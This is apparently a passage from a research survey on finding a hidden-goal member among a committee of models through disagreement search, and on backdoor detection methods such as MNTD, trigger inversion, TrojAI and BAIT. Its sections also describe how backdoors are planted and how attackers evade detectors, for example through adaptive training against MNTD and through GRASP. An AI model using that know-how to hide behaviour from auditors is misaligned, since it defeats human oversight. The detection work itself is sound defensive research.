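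Software could filter out invalid images with less human effort. Riccio and Tonella tested two such programs, which reject an image if a network trained on the original data reconstructs it poorly. The programs agreed with the assessors 78% of the time, but they rejected some valid images and accepted some invalid ones. Of the 75 handwritten digits from DeepXplore that people recognised, one program rejected 65 and the other 60. On ImageNet, both accepted every image, including four from SinVAD in which neither assessor saw a real object. Such a filter measures how closely an image resembles the training data, so it could also discard the unusual but meaningful inputs on which hidden behaviour might appear.

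### Choosing from real photographs

Pool selection uses no artificial images. *I Am Going MAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses it to compare image classifiers in a "maximum discrepancy competition". The competition adapts a 2008 method by Wang and Simoncelli for comparing models of perceived image quality, which altered a picture to raise or lower one model's score while keeping the other's fixed.

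Wang and colleagues downloaded 168,000 photographs from Flickr, covering 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They used only photographs uploaded after 2013, to keep the pool independent of ImageNet. Eleven classifiers then labelled the whole pool.

When two models label the same image differently, the disagreement matters less if they choose two breeds of dog than if one chooses a dog and the other a watermelon. To measure how far apart two labels are, Wang and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges concepts from general to specific. The distance is the sum of the weights along the shortest path between the labels. Each link has a weight proportional to 2⁻ˡ, where l is the depth of its upper end, so links between general concepts count for much more. "Fountain" and "church" are 0.0859 apart, while "drake" and "American coot", two water birds, are 0.0037 apart.

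The competition works as follows:

1. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, discard every image on which either classifier gives its answer a probability below 0.8.
2. Keep the 30 remaining images with the greatest distance between the two answers, allowing at most three with the same predicted label.
3. Ask five people whether the image contains the first classifier's answer and whether it contains the second's, and take the majority view.
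4. Calculate both classifiers' accuracy on the 30 images, take the ratio, and combine the ratios from all the pairs into one ranking.

The judges, graduate students in computer vision, labelled 1,650 images, about 1% of the pool. This number does not depend on the size of the pool, so a larger pool takes more computing time but no more human labour.

In 53.5% of the images with the largest and most confident disagreements, one classifier was right and the other wrong. Both were wrong in 13.6%. In the remaining 32.9%, both were right, usually because the photograph contained two objects, such as guacamole in a mortar.

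| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Rank by accuracy | Rank in the competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSL-ResNeXt101 | 85.44 | 1 | 2 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.48 | 2 | 1 |
| PNASNet-5-Large | 82.74 | 3 | 7 |
| NASNet-A-Large | 82.51 | 4 | 4 |
| SENet154 | 81.30 | 5 | 3 |
| WRN101-2 | 78.85 | 6 | 6 |
| SE-ResNet-101 | 78.40 | 7 | 5 |
| ResNeXt101 | 78.19 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet101 | 77.37 | 9 | 10 |
| VGG16BN | 73.36 | 10 | 9 |
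| ResNet34 | 73.31 | 11 | 11 |

The two rankings are similar, with a reported rank correlation of 0.89. PNASNet-5-Large moved the most, falling from third to seventh. VGG16BN, which is about as accurate as ResNet34 on ImageNet, ranked above both ResNet34 and the more accurate ResNet101.

The selected images also showed patterns in the classifiers' predictions that an accuracy score doesn't capture. Some classifiers predicted, with high confidence, a snorkel in underwater scenes or a toaster next to toasted bread when the object wasn't there. WSL-ResNeXt101 tended to label objects in the foreground, while EfficientNet-B7 tended to label objects in the background.

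Two of the competition's rules could hide a goal-driven member. If its answers differed only slightly from the others', such as by naming the wrong water bird, the images they disagreed on would rank near the bottom by semantic distance. The confidence rule would remove those images entirely if the member gave its wrong answers a probability below 0.8. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measure does not fully match human judgement and that the confidence rule lacks a firm theoretical basis.

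### Controversial stimuli

Both classifiers can be right in the competition because each one names a single object. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, removed this possibility by having each model give a separate probability for the presence of every class. They then constructed images that one model recognised as class a but not class b, and the other as class b but not class a. For models A and B, the score of an image is:

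c = min{ p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) }

Suppose A assigns probability 0.95 to 7 and 0.05 to 3, while B assigns 0.80 to 3 and 0.10 to 7. The four terms are 0.95, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, so the score is 0.80. Because the score is the smallest term, it is high only when all four conditions hold.

Whatever a person then answers, at least one model is wrong. If the person sees only a 7, B is wrong, and if they see only a 3, A is wrong. If they see both digits or neither, both models are wrong. Every such image is therefore an adversarial example for at least one of the models. Not every adversarial example causes a disagreement, though, because some fool both models in the same way.

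The search starts from random noise and follows the gradient of a smoothed version of the score. Golan and colleagues kept images that scored at least 0.75. Their first experiment compared nine models of handwritten digits. Some were ordinary classifiers, which learn only to map images to labels, and two of these were also trained on adversarial examples. Others were generative models, which learn what images of each digit look like and choose the digit that best explains the image.

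The 36 pairs of models and 90 ordered pairs of digits allow up to 3,240 images. Thirty people viewed 720 of these, 20 for each pair of models, along with 100 ordinary test images. For each image, they rated the probability that each of the ten digits was present. Golan and colleagues scored each model by the correlation between its probabilities and the human ratings.

A generative model called Analysis by Synthesis (ABS) predicted the ratings best, though no model did as well as the average of the other participants' ratings. On the ordinary test images alone, however, the ordinary classifiers did better than ABS, so a conventional test would have been misleading about which model best matched people's judgments of digits.

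The second experiment used seven models of CIFAR-10 and two batches of images, each with 420 constructed and 60 ordinary ones. A new group of 30 participants judged each batch. The best model overall was a hybrid trained both to classify images and to learn what they look like. On the constructed images alone, it was not significantly better than the two models trained on adversarial examples.

The search had no rule to keep the images realistic. When it compared two ordinary classifiers, it usually produced patterns that meant nothing to people. When one of the digit models was generative, it almost always produced a recognisable digit, and people usually agreed with the generative model. A committee could therefore get more meaningful disagreements by including one member whose judgements are close to human ones. Without such a member, people will mostly answer "neither", which counts against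 both models but does not help tell a goal-driven member from an honest one.

### Controversial sentences

Text has no equivalent of an imperceptible change to a pixel, because a reader can see every altered word. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), Golan, Siegelman and colleagues applied the method to nine language models, from simple counts of word pairs to GPT-2. They looked for pairs of eight-word sentences where two models disagreed about which sentence was more probable. One hundred people then judged which sentence in a pair they would be more likely to encounter.

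Some pairs came from existing text. To construct others, the program started from a natural sentence n and solved this problem:

minimise log p(s | R), subject to log p(s | A) ≥ log p(n | A)

The program tries to make the new sentence s as improbable as possible under model R while keeping it at least as probable as the original under model A. It changes one word at a time, choosing from a vocabulary of 29,157, and stops when it finds no improvement at eight positions in a row. There are about 5 × 10³⁵ possible eight-word sequences, so the search tries only a tiny fraction of them and can stop at a sentence that is better than its near neighbours but not the best overall.

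The nine models did not differ significantly in how well they predicted human choices on randomly chosen pairs of natural sentences. They differed widely on controversial pairs, and the weakest models did far worse than chance on the constructed ones. GPT-2 matched people best over all the trials but made clear mistakes. One search started from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" and produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys" by lowering the sentence's probability under GPT-2 while keeping it at least as probable under ELECTRA, another of the nine models. People usually preferred the original sentences to the constructed ones, even where the constructed ones were at least as probable under the stronger models.

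The sentence experiment shows that disagreement search can work on text without computing gradients through the words. But it compared the probabilities that models assigned to short sentences, not their answers to requests, and its eight-word limit excludes triggers that depend on a long context.

### Steering an image generator

A generative model can limit a search to realistic inputs without restricting it to a fixed collection. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) did this with a three-dimensional model of human faces in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*. They compared six networks that shared an architecture but had different training tasks or data. The search adjusted the shape and texture settings of 144 faces so that the networks would differ on how dissimilar the faces in each pair were. Thirty people then arranged the pairs by dissimilarity. Two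 other groups of thirty did the same, one with randomly chosen faces and the other with faces spaced at regular distances.

Unlike either comparison set, the optimised set revealed a single best network, and a second optimised set gave the same result. This network had been trained to recover the face model's settings from an image, which may have given it an advantage because the same face model had produced the test images.

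Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, used a much broader generator, the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by an encoded text prompt. With the sampling method they chose, the same noise and prompt always produce the same image. Their program can therefore trace how a classifier's output depends on the generator's inputs:

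1. Start with random noise and the prompt "a photograph of" followed by the name of a class y.
2. Generate an image and give it to classifiers f and g.
3. Calculate p_f(y) − p_g(y), the difference in the probability they give to that class.
4. Follow the gradient of this difference back through the whole generating process, and adjust the starting noise and the encoded prompt at every step.
5. Generate a new image and repeat.

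The search adjusts the encoded prompt directly rather than its wording, so it can go beyond what a person would think to put in a prompt.

Augustin and colleagues first compared a standard classifier with one trained to resist adversarial examples. In the resulting images, the objects kept their shapes, but their surfaces became smooth and cartoon-like. The resistant classifier still classified them correctly, while the standard one gave the correct class zero probability. This confirmed earlier findings that this kind of training makes classifiers rely more on shape.

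Augustin and colleagues then compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by how closely it matches the text of each class name. CLIP called waffles "waffle iron", stone bridges "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". It gave "space bar" for a picture that combined the words with a background of outer space. They also found real photographs of similar scenes in LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them. These photographs are stronger evidence than the generated images alone because they show that the errors do not depend on a peculiarity of the generator.

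In another comparison, the search produced images of empty wine glasses that one classifier called "goblet" and the other "red wine". Both were wrong, because ImageNet has no class for an empty wine glass.

These errors affect whole families of images, and a gradient search tends to find such broad errors first. The generator also tends to produce scenes that were common in its training data. If a trigger depends on an exact arrangement of pixels, the generator may be unable to produce it, even though a search that alters pixels directly could.

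### The cost and reliability of human judges

People can judge only a small fraction of the disagreements a search might return. In the sentence experiment, each participant received $5.95 for 165 judgements, or about 3.6 cents per judgement. At that rate, ten judgements on each of a million disagreements would cost about $360,000. Longer answers or questions for experts would cost much more.

Human judges also disagree with one another. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two assessors disagreed about the validity of 24% to 32% of the house-number images, depending on the program. In Golan and colleagues' sentence experiment, ten people saw each pair. At least nine of them made the same choice for 52.2% of the randomly chosen natural pairs, but for only 36.6% of the controversial natural pairs. People were therefore less reliable judges of the realistic sentences that divided the models.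 This could be a serious problem in a search for subtle misbehaviour, because most judges may choose a wrong answer that seems reasonable.

### Reaching a rare trigger that looks ordinary

Suppose one member behaves differently only when a photograph shows a yellow umbrella lying beside a blue bicycle, which one photograph in a billion does. A person shown such a photograph could easily tell that the member had labelled it wrongly, but would probably take it for an ordinary mistake. Finding such a photograph to show them is harder.

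A pool of 168,000 images would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of containing such a photograph. A pool of five billion, roughly the size of LAION-5B, would contain about five on average and have a better than 99% chance of containing at least one, but every member would have to process all five billion images. If even one ordinary photograph in a thousand caused a confident disagreement, the five trigger photographs would be mixed in with five million ordinary ones. An odd-one-out score would remove many of these, but it would keep those on which a single honest member makes a mistake.

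Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte's search starts from noise and would be very unlikely to produce the whole scene by chance. Steering an image generator is more promising because a generator can combine an umbrella and a bicycle even if no photograph in its training data did. If the member reacts slightly to a yellow umbrella alone, the search can follow that reaction and may add the bicycle later. If the member reacts only to the complete scene, the search will follow ordinary biases instead.

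Investigators could combine the generator with a pool, much as Augustin and colleagues did to check CLIP's errors. If the generated images kept showing yellow umbrellas, they could retrieve real photographs of yellow umbrellas and run the whole committee on them. If one in 100,000 of those photographs also showed a blue bicycle beside the umbrella, investigators would need about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of including the trigger, compared with three billion photographs chosen at random. This smaller search is possible only if the generated images have already shown part of the trigger.

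## Tests with planted hidden behaviour

Experimenters who plant backdoors know which models misbehave and on which inputs, so they can measure how often a search succeeds. In a well-known example, an attacker adds a sticker to some training photographs of stop signs, labels them as speed-limit signs and trains a network on the full set. The network classifies ordinary signs about as accurately as a network without the backdoor, but it classifies stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. An experimenter who trains many networks with and without backdoors can count how many backdoored networks a detector catches and how many clean ones it wrongly flags. Such tests come closer than any other experiments on classifiers to showing whether a search could expose a hidden goal.

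Detectors have often done very well in such tests, but most need hundreds of models labelled clean or poisoned, and nobody has such examples for hidden goals. The usual measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned model higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Litmus patterns

In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) built a backdoor detector by looking for a few images to which clean and backdoored networks respond differently, whatever patch triggers the backdoor. For each of four image datasets, they trained between 1,000 and 4,000 networks, half of them with a backdoor. Each backdoor used a patch 5 or 7 pixels wide that made the network assign images of one class to another. They designed 20 patches, using ten to fit the detector and the other ten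 to test it.

The detector consists of M images, z₁ to z_M, and a simple classifier h that judges a network by its outputs on them. Kolouri and colleagues optimise the images and the classifier together:

minimise Σ_n L( h( f_n(z₁), …, f_n(z_M) ), c_n ) + λ Σ_m R(z_m)

Here f_n(z_m) is the list of class scores that network n gives to image z_m, and c_n indicates whether that network is poisoned. The loss L rises when h misclassifies a network. R penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The optimisation follows the gradient back through the networks to the images, as DeepXplore does, but sums the loss over hundreds of networks. Testing a new network takes M runs, or about 20 milliseconds for a traffic-sign network.

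The table gives the AUC for these patterns, for ten images of random noise, and for a version of Neural Cleanse, a slower program that tries to reconstruct the trigger.

| Networks | 10 noise images | Neural Cleanse version | 1 pattern | 5 patterns | 10 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, first architecture | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
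| Traffic signs, second architecture | 0.58 | not run | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.54 | not run | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

On handwritten digits, even a single noise image gave an AUC of 0.94. Poisoning had therefore changed those networks' outputs on inputs far from the trigger, and such a backdoor is much easier to find than one that affects a single exact input. On the harder datasets, noise was close to useless, but the optimised patterns still worked. Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each optimised pattern becomes a collection of many possible triggers, so a poisoned network is likely to respond to some part of it.

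This method searches for disagreement between two groups of networks instead of between individual networks. Clean networks also differ from one another, but those differences do not help h separate the groups, so the optimisation gains nothing from them. DeepXplore has no such protection against ordinary disagreement. The protection requires many networks that are known to be poisoned, and the method only classifies a network as clean or poisoned, without identifying the trigger.

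The patterns also worked less well when the trigger size changed. On traffic signs, five patterns fitted to 7-pixel patches had an AUC of 0.83 on 5-pixel patches, and the reverse gave 0.80. An attacker with full access to the patterns and the classifier could train a poisoned network to pass the test.

### Tuned queries and an informed attacker

A defender may not know what kind of trigger to expect. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, dealt with this by generating a wide range of backdoors. Their system, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), poisons an input x as follows:

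x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x)

The mask m sets where the trigger goes, t is its pattern, and α sets its transparency. The defender draws these at random, along with the target class and the share of poisoned data, to train 2,048 poisoned "shadow" models, then compares them with 2,048 clean ones. The shadow models can be inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, the defender had only 2% of the training data, so the clean shadow models averaged 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the clean models under test.

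MNTD then uses *query tuning*. It starts with ten random inputs, called queries, and adjusts them by gradient descent while training a small network to classify models by their outputs on those queries. The defender needs the weights of the shadow models, but only the outputs of the model under test. The average AUC was 0.97 across nine tests on images, speech commands, electricity records and film reviews. Film reviews had the lowest score, 0.89. Gradients cannot adjust words directly, so for that task MNTD fed the queries in at the layer that represents words as numbers.

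The detector also worked on many triggers outside the range used in training. For large shapes such as hearts and watermarks, the AUC was 0.97 or higher on digits and between 0.89 and 0.98 on CIFAR-10. In a test on photographs of cats and dogs, where the shadow models never had the same architecture as the target, the AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.90.

Xu and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the tuned queries and the judging network. The attacker adds the detector's suspicion score to the training loss, which lowers the score while preserving the backdoor. This always evaded the plain version of MNTD, with almost no loss of accuracy or attack success. A robust version of MNTD draws random weights for the judging network after the attacker has finished, and tunes only the queries. Attackers who trained against a judging network with different random weights reduced the robust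 version's average AUC to about 0.89, with results between 0.76 and 0.97.

The plain version did much worse in a later test by Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (*NNoculation*, 2020), failing on six of eight poisoned networks. One of the six had a backdoor that responded only when a red square and a yellow triangle appeared together, and MNTD gave it a detection probability of zero. For the four face-recognition networks, with triggers such as lipstick and sunglasses, the probabilities were between 49% and 56%. Veldanda and colleagues suspect that the method failed because Xu and colleagues had evaluated it only on small datasets and networks.

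### Reconstructing the trigger

*Trigger inversion* starts from the suspect model and works backwards to a change that would make it misbehave. Neural Cleanse, the best-known early example, looks for a small patch that sends many different images to the same class. For each class y, the search can be written as:

minimise Σ_x L( f((1 − m)·x + m·t), y ) + λ·‖m‖₁

The first term is small when the patched images all receive class y, and the second penalises large patches. In a clean network, it usually takes a large patch to make the network classify every image as a cat, but a backdoor targeting that class lets a much smaller patch work. If nine classes each need a patch of about 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 12, the tenth class is probably the attacker's target.

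The method requires a separate optimisation for every class, or for every pair of source and target classes if the trigger works on only one source class. Kolouri and colleagues' version took about 30 minutes for a single traffic-sign network. The method can also fail when the trigger is large. Neural Cleanse returned patches that looked little like sunglasses for a face-recognition network with a sunglasses trigger, and it identified the right target class for only two of Veldanda and colleagues' eight networks.

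Ordinary training also produces shortcuts, so a small patch does not prove tampering. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, call these shortcuts "natural" trojans and give the example of a model that associates cows with grass. They also describe Ex-Ray, a program that reduces these false alarms. Ex-Ray identifies the internal features that distinguish two classes in clean images, then checks whether the patch mostly changes those features. If it does, the shortcut is probably natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one earlier scanner by 17% to 41%.

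A clean comparison model offers another way to tell the two apart. If a patch changes the suspect's answers and leaves the clean model's answers alone, a natural shortcut in the shared training data is a less likely explanation. The search could include this condition from the start by adding a penalty whenever clean model g changes its answer:

minimise Σ_x [ L( f(x′), y ) + μ·L( g(x′), g(x) ) ] + λ·‖m‖₁

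Here x′ is the patched image and μ sets the weight of the penalty. This objective is close to DeepXplore's, except that the same small change must work on many inputs. That requirement should exclude many weaknesses that affect only one image. Some natural shortcuts would remain, since separately trained models do not all learn the same ones.

Trigger inversion depends on the suspect model reacting to inputs that resemble the trigger, which models with planted backdoors often do. Reese and colleagues note that slight variations of a trigger can activate a backdoor, and that a poisoned model may differ from clean ones on some inputs without any trigger. These side effects can guide a gradient search, but an attacker can reduce them. GRASP, an attack from one of the TrojAI teams, changes how the model responds to inputs near the trigger so that gradient-based inversion misses the trigger, while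 the backdoor still works.

### Inversion in language models

Inversion is harder for text because a word cannot be changed by a small amount. PICCOLO, another program in the TrojAI report, replaces an unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. It adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the most probable words. It does not need to recover the exact phrase. On 3,839 models for language tasks, about half of them poisoned, its AUC was around 0.9.

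For large language models, BAIT avoids the search for a trigger altogether. It looks for the sentence that the backdoor makes the model produce:

1. Take a set of ordinary prompts and add the same candidate first token, a word or part of a word, after each one.
2. Find the tokens that the model considers most likely to come next, averaged over all the prompts.
3. Add one of these and repeat, keeping several candidate sequences where the choice is uncertain.
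4. Flag the model if it strongly favours one particular continuation regardless of the prompt.

This works because training on a fixed sentence also teaches the model to complete it once it has begun, even when the trigger is absent. It also reduces the search, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10²² five-token triggers but only 30,000 first tokens for the sentence. In tests on 125 language models, including three closed models from OpenAI that the experimenters had fine-tuned, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with an average of 0.61 for five methods adapted from other searches.

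But the backdoors in these tests all produced a fixed response, such as one sentence of propaganda or a malicious command. If a model gave different misleading answers to different questions, there might be no common sentence to find. BAIT would then lose its main advantage, and the investigator would again have to find the inputs that bring out the behaviour.

### The TrojAI competitions

TrojAI was the longest public trial of these methods. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started it in 2020 and ran it in rounds. In most rounds, teams received models labelled as clean or poisoned, built a detector, and submitted it for testing on models they had not seen. The first rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds added models for sentiment analysis, identifying people and places in text, question answering, object detection, game-like navigation, malware detection and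 network traffic. A round on large language models followed in April 2024.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as the models grew. They list AUCs for 17 rounds in which teams used it, which they say is more than half of the total, so the list probably leaves out rounds where it worked less well. The best AUC was between 0.86 and 0.96 in each of the twelve listed image and text rounds up to early 2023. It was 0.71 for network traffic and 1.00 for large language models. Teams using the same general approach sometimes got very different results. In the image round of February 2021, one scored 0.93 and another 0.61.

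The list also includes two perfect scores on navigation tasks, but these scores are not really evidence for inversion. The method described for those rounds measures how strongly an agent's actions and its estimates of future reward depend on each part of its surroundings, then passes these measurements to a classifier trained on known clean and poisoned agents. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not explicitly reconstruct a trigger.

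The main rival was *weight analysis*, which inspects a model's parameters without running it. In 2024, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, showed that a very simple version could match or beat more elaborate detectors. Their program takes models of the same architecture and does the following:

1. Subtract the weights of the original pretrained model, if the models share one, and adjust for differences in scale.
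2. Keep the 25 blocks of weights that best separate clean from poisoned models in the training set.
3. From those blocks, keep the 1,000 individual weights that separate them best.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which adds up the chosen weights with different multipliers and turns the total into a probability of poisoning.

Three rounds allow a direct comparison of AUCs.

| Round | Best trigger inversion | Linear weight classifier |
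|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.52 |

In the February 2023 round, the test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. The weight classifier did hardly better than guessing, and the only technique on the leaderboard to score above 0.8 was a form of trigger inversion. Inversion has an advantage here because it examines each suspect model separately and needs fewer examples of past attacks. But it still has to assume something about the trigger. For example, ODSCAN, which scored 0.93, searched only for polygon-shaped patches.

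Weight analysis can sometimes detect a trigger it was not fitted on. Huster and colleagues trained networks on pictures of clothing with either a checkerboard or a watermark trigger, then fitted the detector on one trigger and tested it on the other. The AUCs were between 0.83 and 1.00 when they sorted the weights in each block by size, and between 0.45 and 0.63 when they did not.

Sorting removes differences in the order of hidden units between training runs. It raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of digit networks and from 0.44 to 0.90 on one set of traffic-sign networks. When all the models came from the same pretrained network, sorting usually did not help and often hurt.

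A shared ancestor can also help weight analysis. Subtracting its weights raised the score from 0.90 to 0.96 in the 2022 object-detection round and from 0.90 to 0.97 in a round on question answering. This method can't be used on a committee whose members all started from random weights, because they have no common ancestor.

Weight analysis is fast, but it generally needs about 50 training models for each architecture, and signs of a backdoor are harder to find in large models with spare capacity. It also gives only a probability that a model has a backdoor. Trigger inversion can produce a candidate trigger that investigators can run on every member of a committee. Neither approach defends against all of the cryptographic backdoors described earlier.

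Despite the perfect scores on language models, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge, because triggers can be abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. They also found that a technique that works on one type of model often fails on another without substantial changes.

### Comparing a suspect with its repaired copy

NNoculation, a defence by Veldanda and colleagues, uses disagreement more directly. It makes a second model by retraining the suspect model on clean images and copies of them with 10% to 60% of the pixels replaced by noise. The retraining uses the highest learning rate and noise level that keep the loss of accuracy within a set limit. This weakens the backdoor without requiring knowledge of the trigger. The defender then runs both models on real inputs and quarantines any input on which they disagree.

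After collecting 200 quarantined images, the defender trains a generative model to turn clean images into images like the quarantined ones, which in effect teaches the model to add the trigger. The defender can then label these images correctly and use them to retrain both networks. On the main set of poisoned networks, retraining with noise alone reduced the attack's success rate from at least 90% to between 0% and 37%, and this second stage reduced it to below 4%. The success rate of the backdoor that required both a red square and a yellow triangle fell to 2.3%. Accuracy on clean images dropped by 3.5 percentage points on average.

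This defence, like the recognition game of Christiano and colleagues, takes effect only once an attacker uses the trigger. In most tests, Veldanda and colleagues assumed that 20% of incoming images contained the trigger, and they found the method worked well on one network once the share exceeded 4%. A trigger that appears naturally and very rarely would be much harder to catch.

Their results for the sunglasses backdoor show why. The suspect and its repaired copy disagreed on about 65% of the triggered images. The two models' accuracies on clean images were 97.9% and 94.2%, so they must have disagreed on between 3.7% and 7.9% of those. If 20% of the inputs contain the trigger, triggered images make up roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the quarantine. If only one input in a million contains it, about one in every 57,000 to 122,000 quarantined images is triggered, and the generative model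 would learn almost nothing about the trigger.

A repaired or compressed copy is a poor reference if it keeps the hidden behaviour. Random noise disrupts a response to sunglasses but might leave a goal intact.

### One altered member in a committee

None of these studies put a single altered model among several clean ones and found it by disagreement search alone. Kolouri, Xu and Huster, each with colleagues, trained detectors on many models already known to be poisoned. Trigger inversion usually examines one suspect model at a time, and NNoculation compares the suspect with a copy of itself on inputs that an attacker supplies. The DeepXplore test came closer because its search compared a polluted digit classifier with a clean one, but the testers already knew which was polluted.

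The closest match is a second version of MNTD that learns only from clean models and flags any model that looks different. Its results were uneven:

| Task | Patch or inserted trigger | Trigger blended across the input |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.62 | 0.50 or below |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Speech commands | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Electricity records | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 0.50 or below | not applicable |

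Xu and colleagues leave the reason for these differences to future work. One possible explanation is that the method tunes its queries only on clean models, so nothing steers them towards inputs on which an altered model would behave differently. A committee search could do better because it would include the suspect model when choosing inputs. But it would have far fewer clean models from which to estimate ordinary variation, perhaps five or ten, compared with the about two thousand that Xu and colleagues trained.

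An accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms when altered models are rare. Kolouri and colleagues report 95.8% accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, in a test where half the networks were poisoned. If their detector were that accurate on both clean and poisoned networks, and only one network in a hundred were poisoned, fewer than one in five of the networks it flagged would have a backdoor.

A more direct test would be to train, say, ten models from different random starts and put a backdoor in one of them. The searchers would not know which model had the backdoor or what kind of trigger to expect. They would also run the same search on committees of only clean models, to learn how often a clean model looks like the odd one out. They would report the share of backdoored models they identified at a fixed false-alarm rate, and how many inputs they had to examine.

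Success in that test would not show how well the search detects a goal that responds to a whole situation, such as a request that gives the model influence over a later decision. Most of the backdoors here always push the model towards the same class or sentence, whereas a goal-driven member's output could differ each time. Trigger inversion assumes that some patch produces the behaviour on every input, and for a goal-driven member such a patch might not exist. Later audits of language models plant more complex behaviour than these backdoors.

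## Surveys of deployed language models

The language models that companies offer to the public have no known fault for a search to find, unlike models with planted backdoors. Researchers have searched for disagreements among these models mostly to rank them or to find gaps in the rules they should follow. The disagreements they describe look like differences in policy, style or ability, and none points clearly to a hidden goal. The models also share many mistakes, which comparing them cannot reveal.

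### Choosing requests and comparing answers

A search over photographs can start from the billions of pictures on the web, but no existing collection of requests covers the full range of what people can ask a language model. Researchers usually have one language model write a pool of requests for the others, so the pool reflects the kinds of requests that model tends to write.

A second problem is comparing the answers. A program can easily check whether two image classifiers chose the same label, but two written answers rarely match word for word, so a useful disagreement score has to compare their meaning. It should treat "take one tablet" and "the dose is a single tablet" as agreement. It should treat "take one tablet" and "take ten tablets" as disagreement, because they have nearly the same wording but the difference in dose could be fatal.

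The cheapest score uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. If h_A and h_B are the embeddings of two answers, the score is:

Embedding distance = 1 − (h_A · h_B) / (‖h_A‖ · ‖h_B‖)

An embedding summarises the whole answer, so two stories on different subjects can have distant embeddings even though both satisfy a request for a story. For the same reason, two pages of medical advice that differ only in the dose may have similar embeddings.

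Another method compares the probabilities that two models assign to each next token. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) divided the KL divergence at each position by the sum of the two models' entropies to find places where both models were fairly certain but disagreed. The method found mostly low-level differences. It also requires access to token probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

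A language model can instead judge the answers. Such a judge does well on narrow questions. For *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), two researchers labelled 100 answers to tasks such as naming a computer scientist, and their final labels all matched the judge's. Broader questions are harder to judge. When three language models judged whether answers obeyed a long set of rules, in a study described below, each pair agreed only 68% to 77% of the time. Judges also tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers.

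A judge can also rate each answer on a written scale, for example from strongly opposing a value to strongly favouring it. A program can then compare the ratings across many models, but they miss any difference that the scale does not describe.

### A discrepancy competition for language models

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran a language-model version of the competition between image classifiers, in which people judged only the photographs on which each pair of classifiers disagreed most. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* compared eight models of that period on scientific knowledge, mathematics, writing and coding. For each skill, the researchers took 3,000 instructions from existing tests and had a language model rewrite them over ten rounds, which produced a pool of 30,000.

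All eight models answered every instruction. For each of the 28 pairs of models, the program then picked ten instructions one at a time, choosing the instruction x with the lowest value of:

similarity of the two answers to x + λ · similarity of x to the instructions already chosen

The second term keeps the program from returning variants of one disagreement. Without it, four of the ten writing instructions in one comparison were about poetry. When the program selected instructions by KL divergence instead, nine of the ten were about poetry.

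Thirteen postgraduate volunteers chose the better answer in each selected pair or declared a tie, and Feng and colleagues turned the results into ratings like those for chess players. For each skill, the volunteers made 280 of the 840,000 possible comparisons.

Feng and colleagues checked the method on seven of the models, using accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems as the correct ranking. The competition reproduced this ranking except that it swapped the last two models. Ranking the models with the same number of random instructions placed the second-best model fifth. With only one trial of each method, this is modest evidence that choosing questions by disagreement works better than choosing them at random.

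Embedding distance can mislead on writing tasks. Most of the selected writing instructions were open-ended, such as requests for a short story, so any two answers would differ. The volunteers tended to prefer longer and more detailed answers. GPT-4-Turbo, which ranked first, wrote 455 words on average, and ChatGLM3-6B, which ranked last, wrote 221. The writing ranking may therefore partly measure length.

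Replacing the embedding score with another automatic measure, or with similarity ratings from GPT-4, hardly changed the ranking of the eight models for writing. But different scores can produce the same ranking from different instructions, and the instructions matter more than the ranking when searching for one deviant member.

### Scenarios that force a choice between values

The largest survey used disagreement to test the rules that models should follow. A *model specification* is a document in which a company describes how its models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, suspected that models would disagree most where such rules conflict or leave a question open. They compared twelve models that were current at the time: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and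 xAI's Grok 4. The survey worked as follows:

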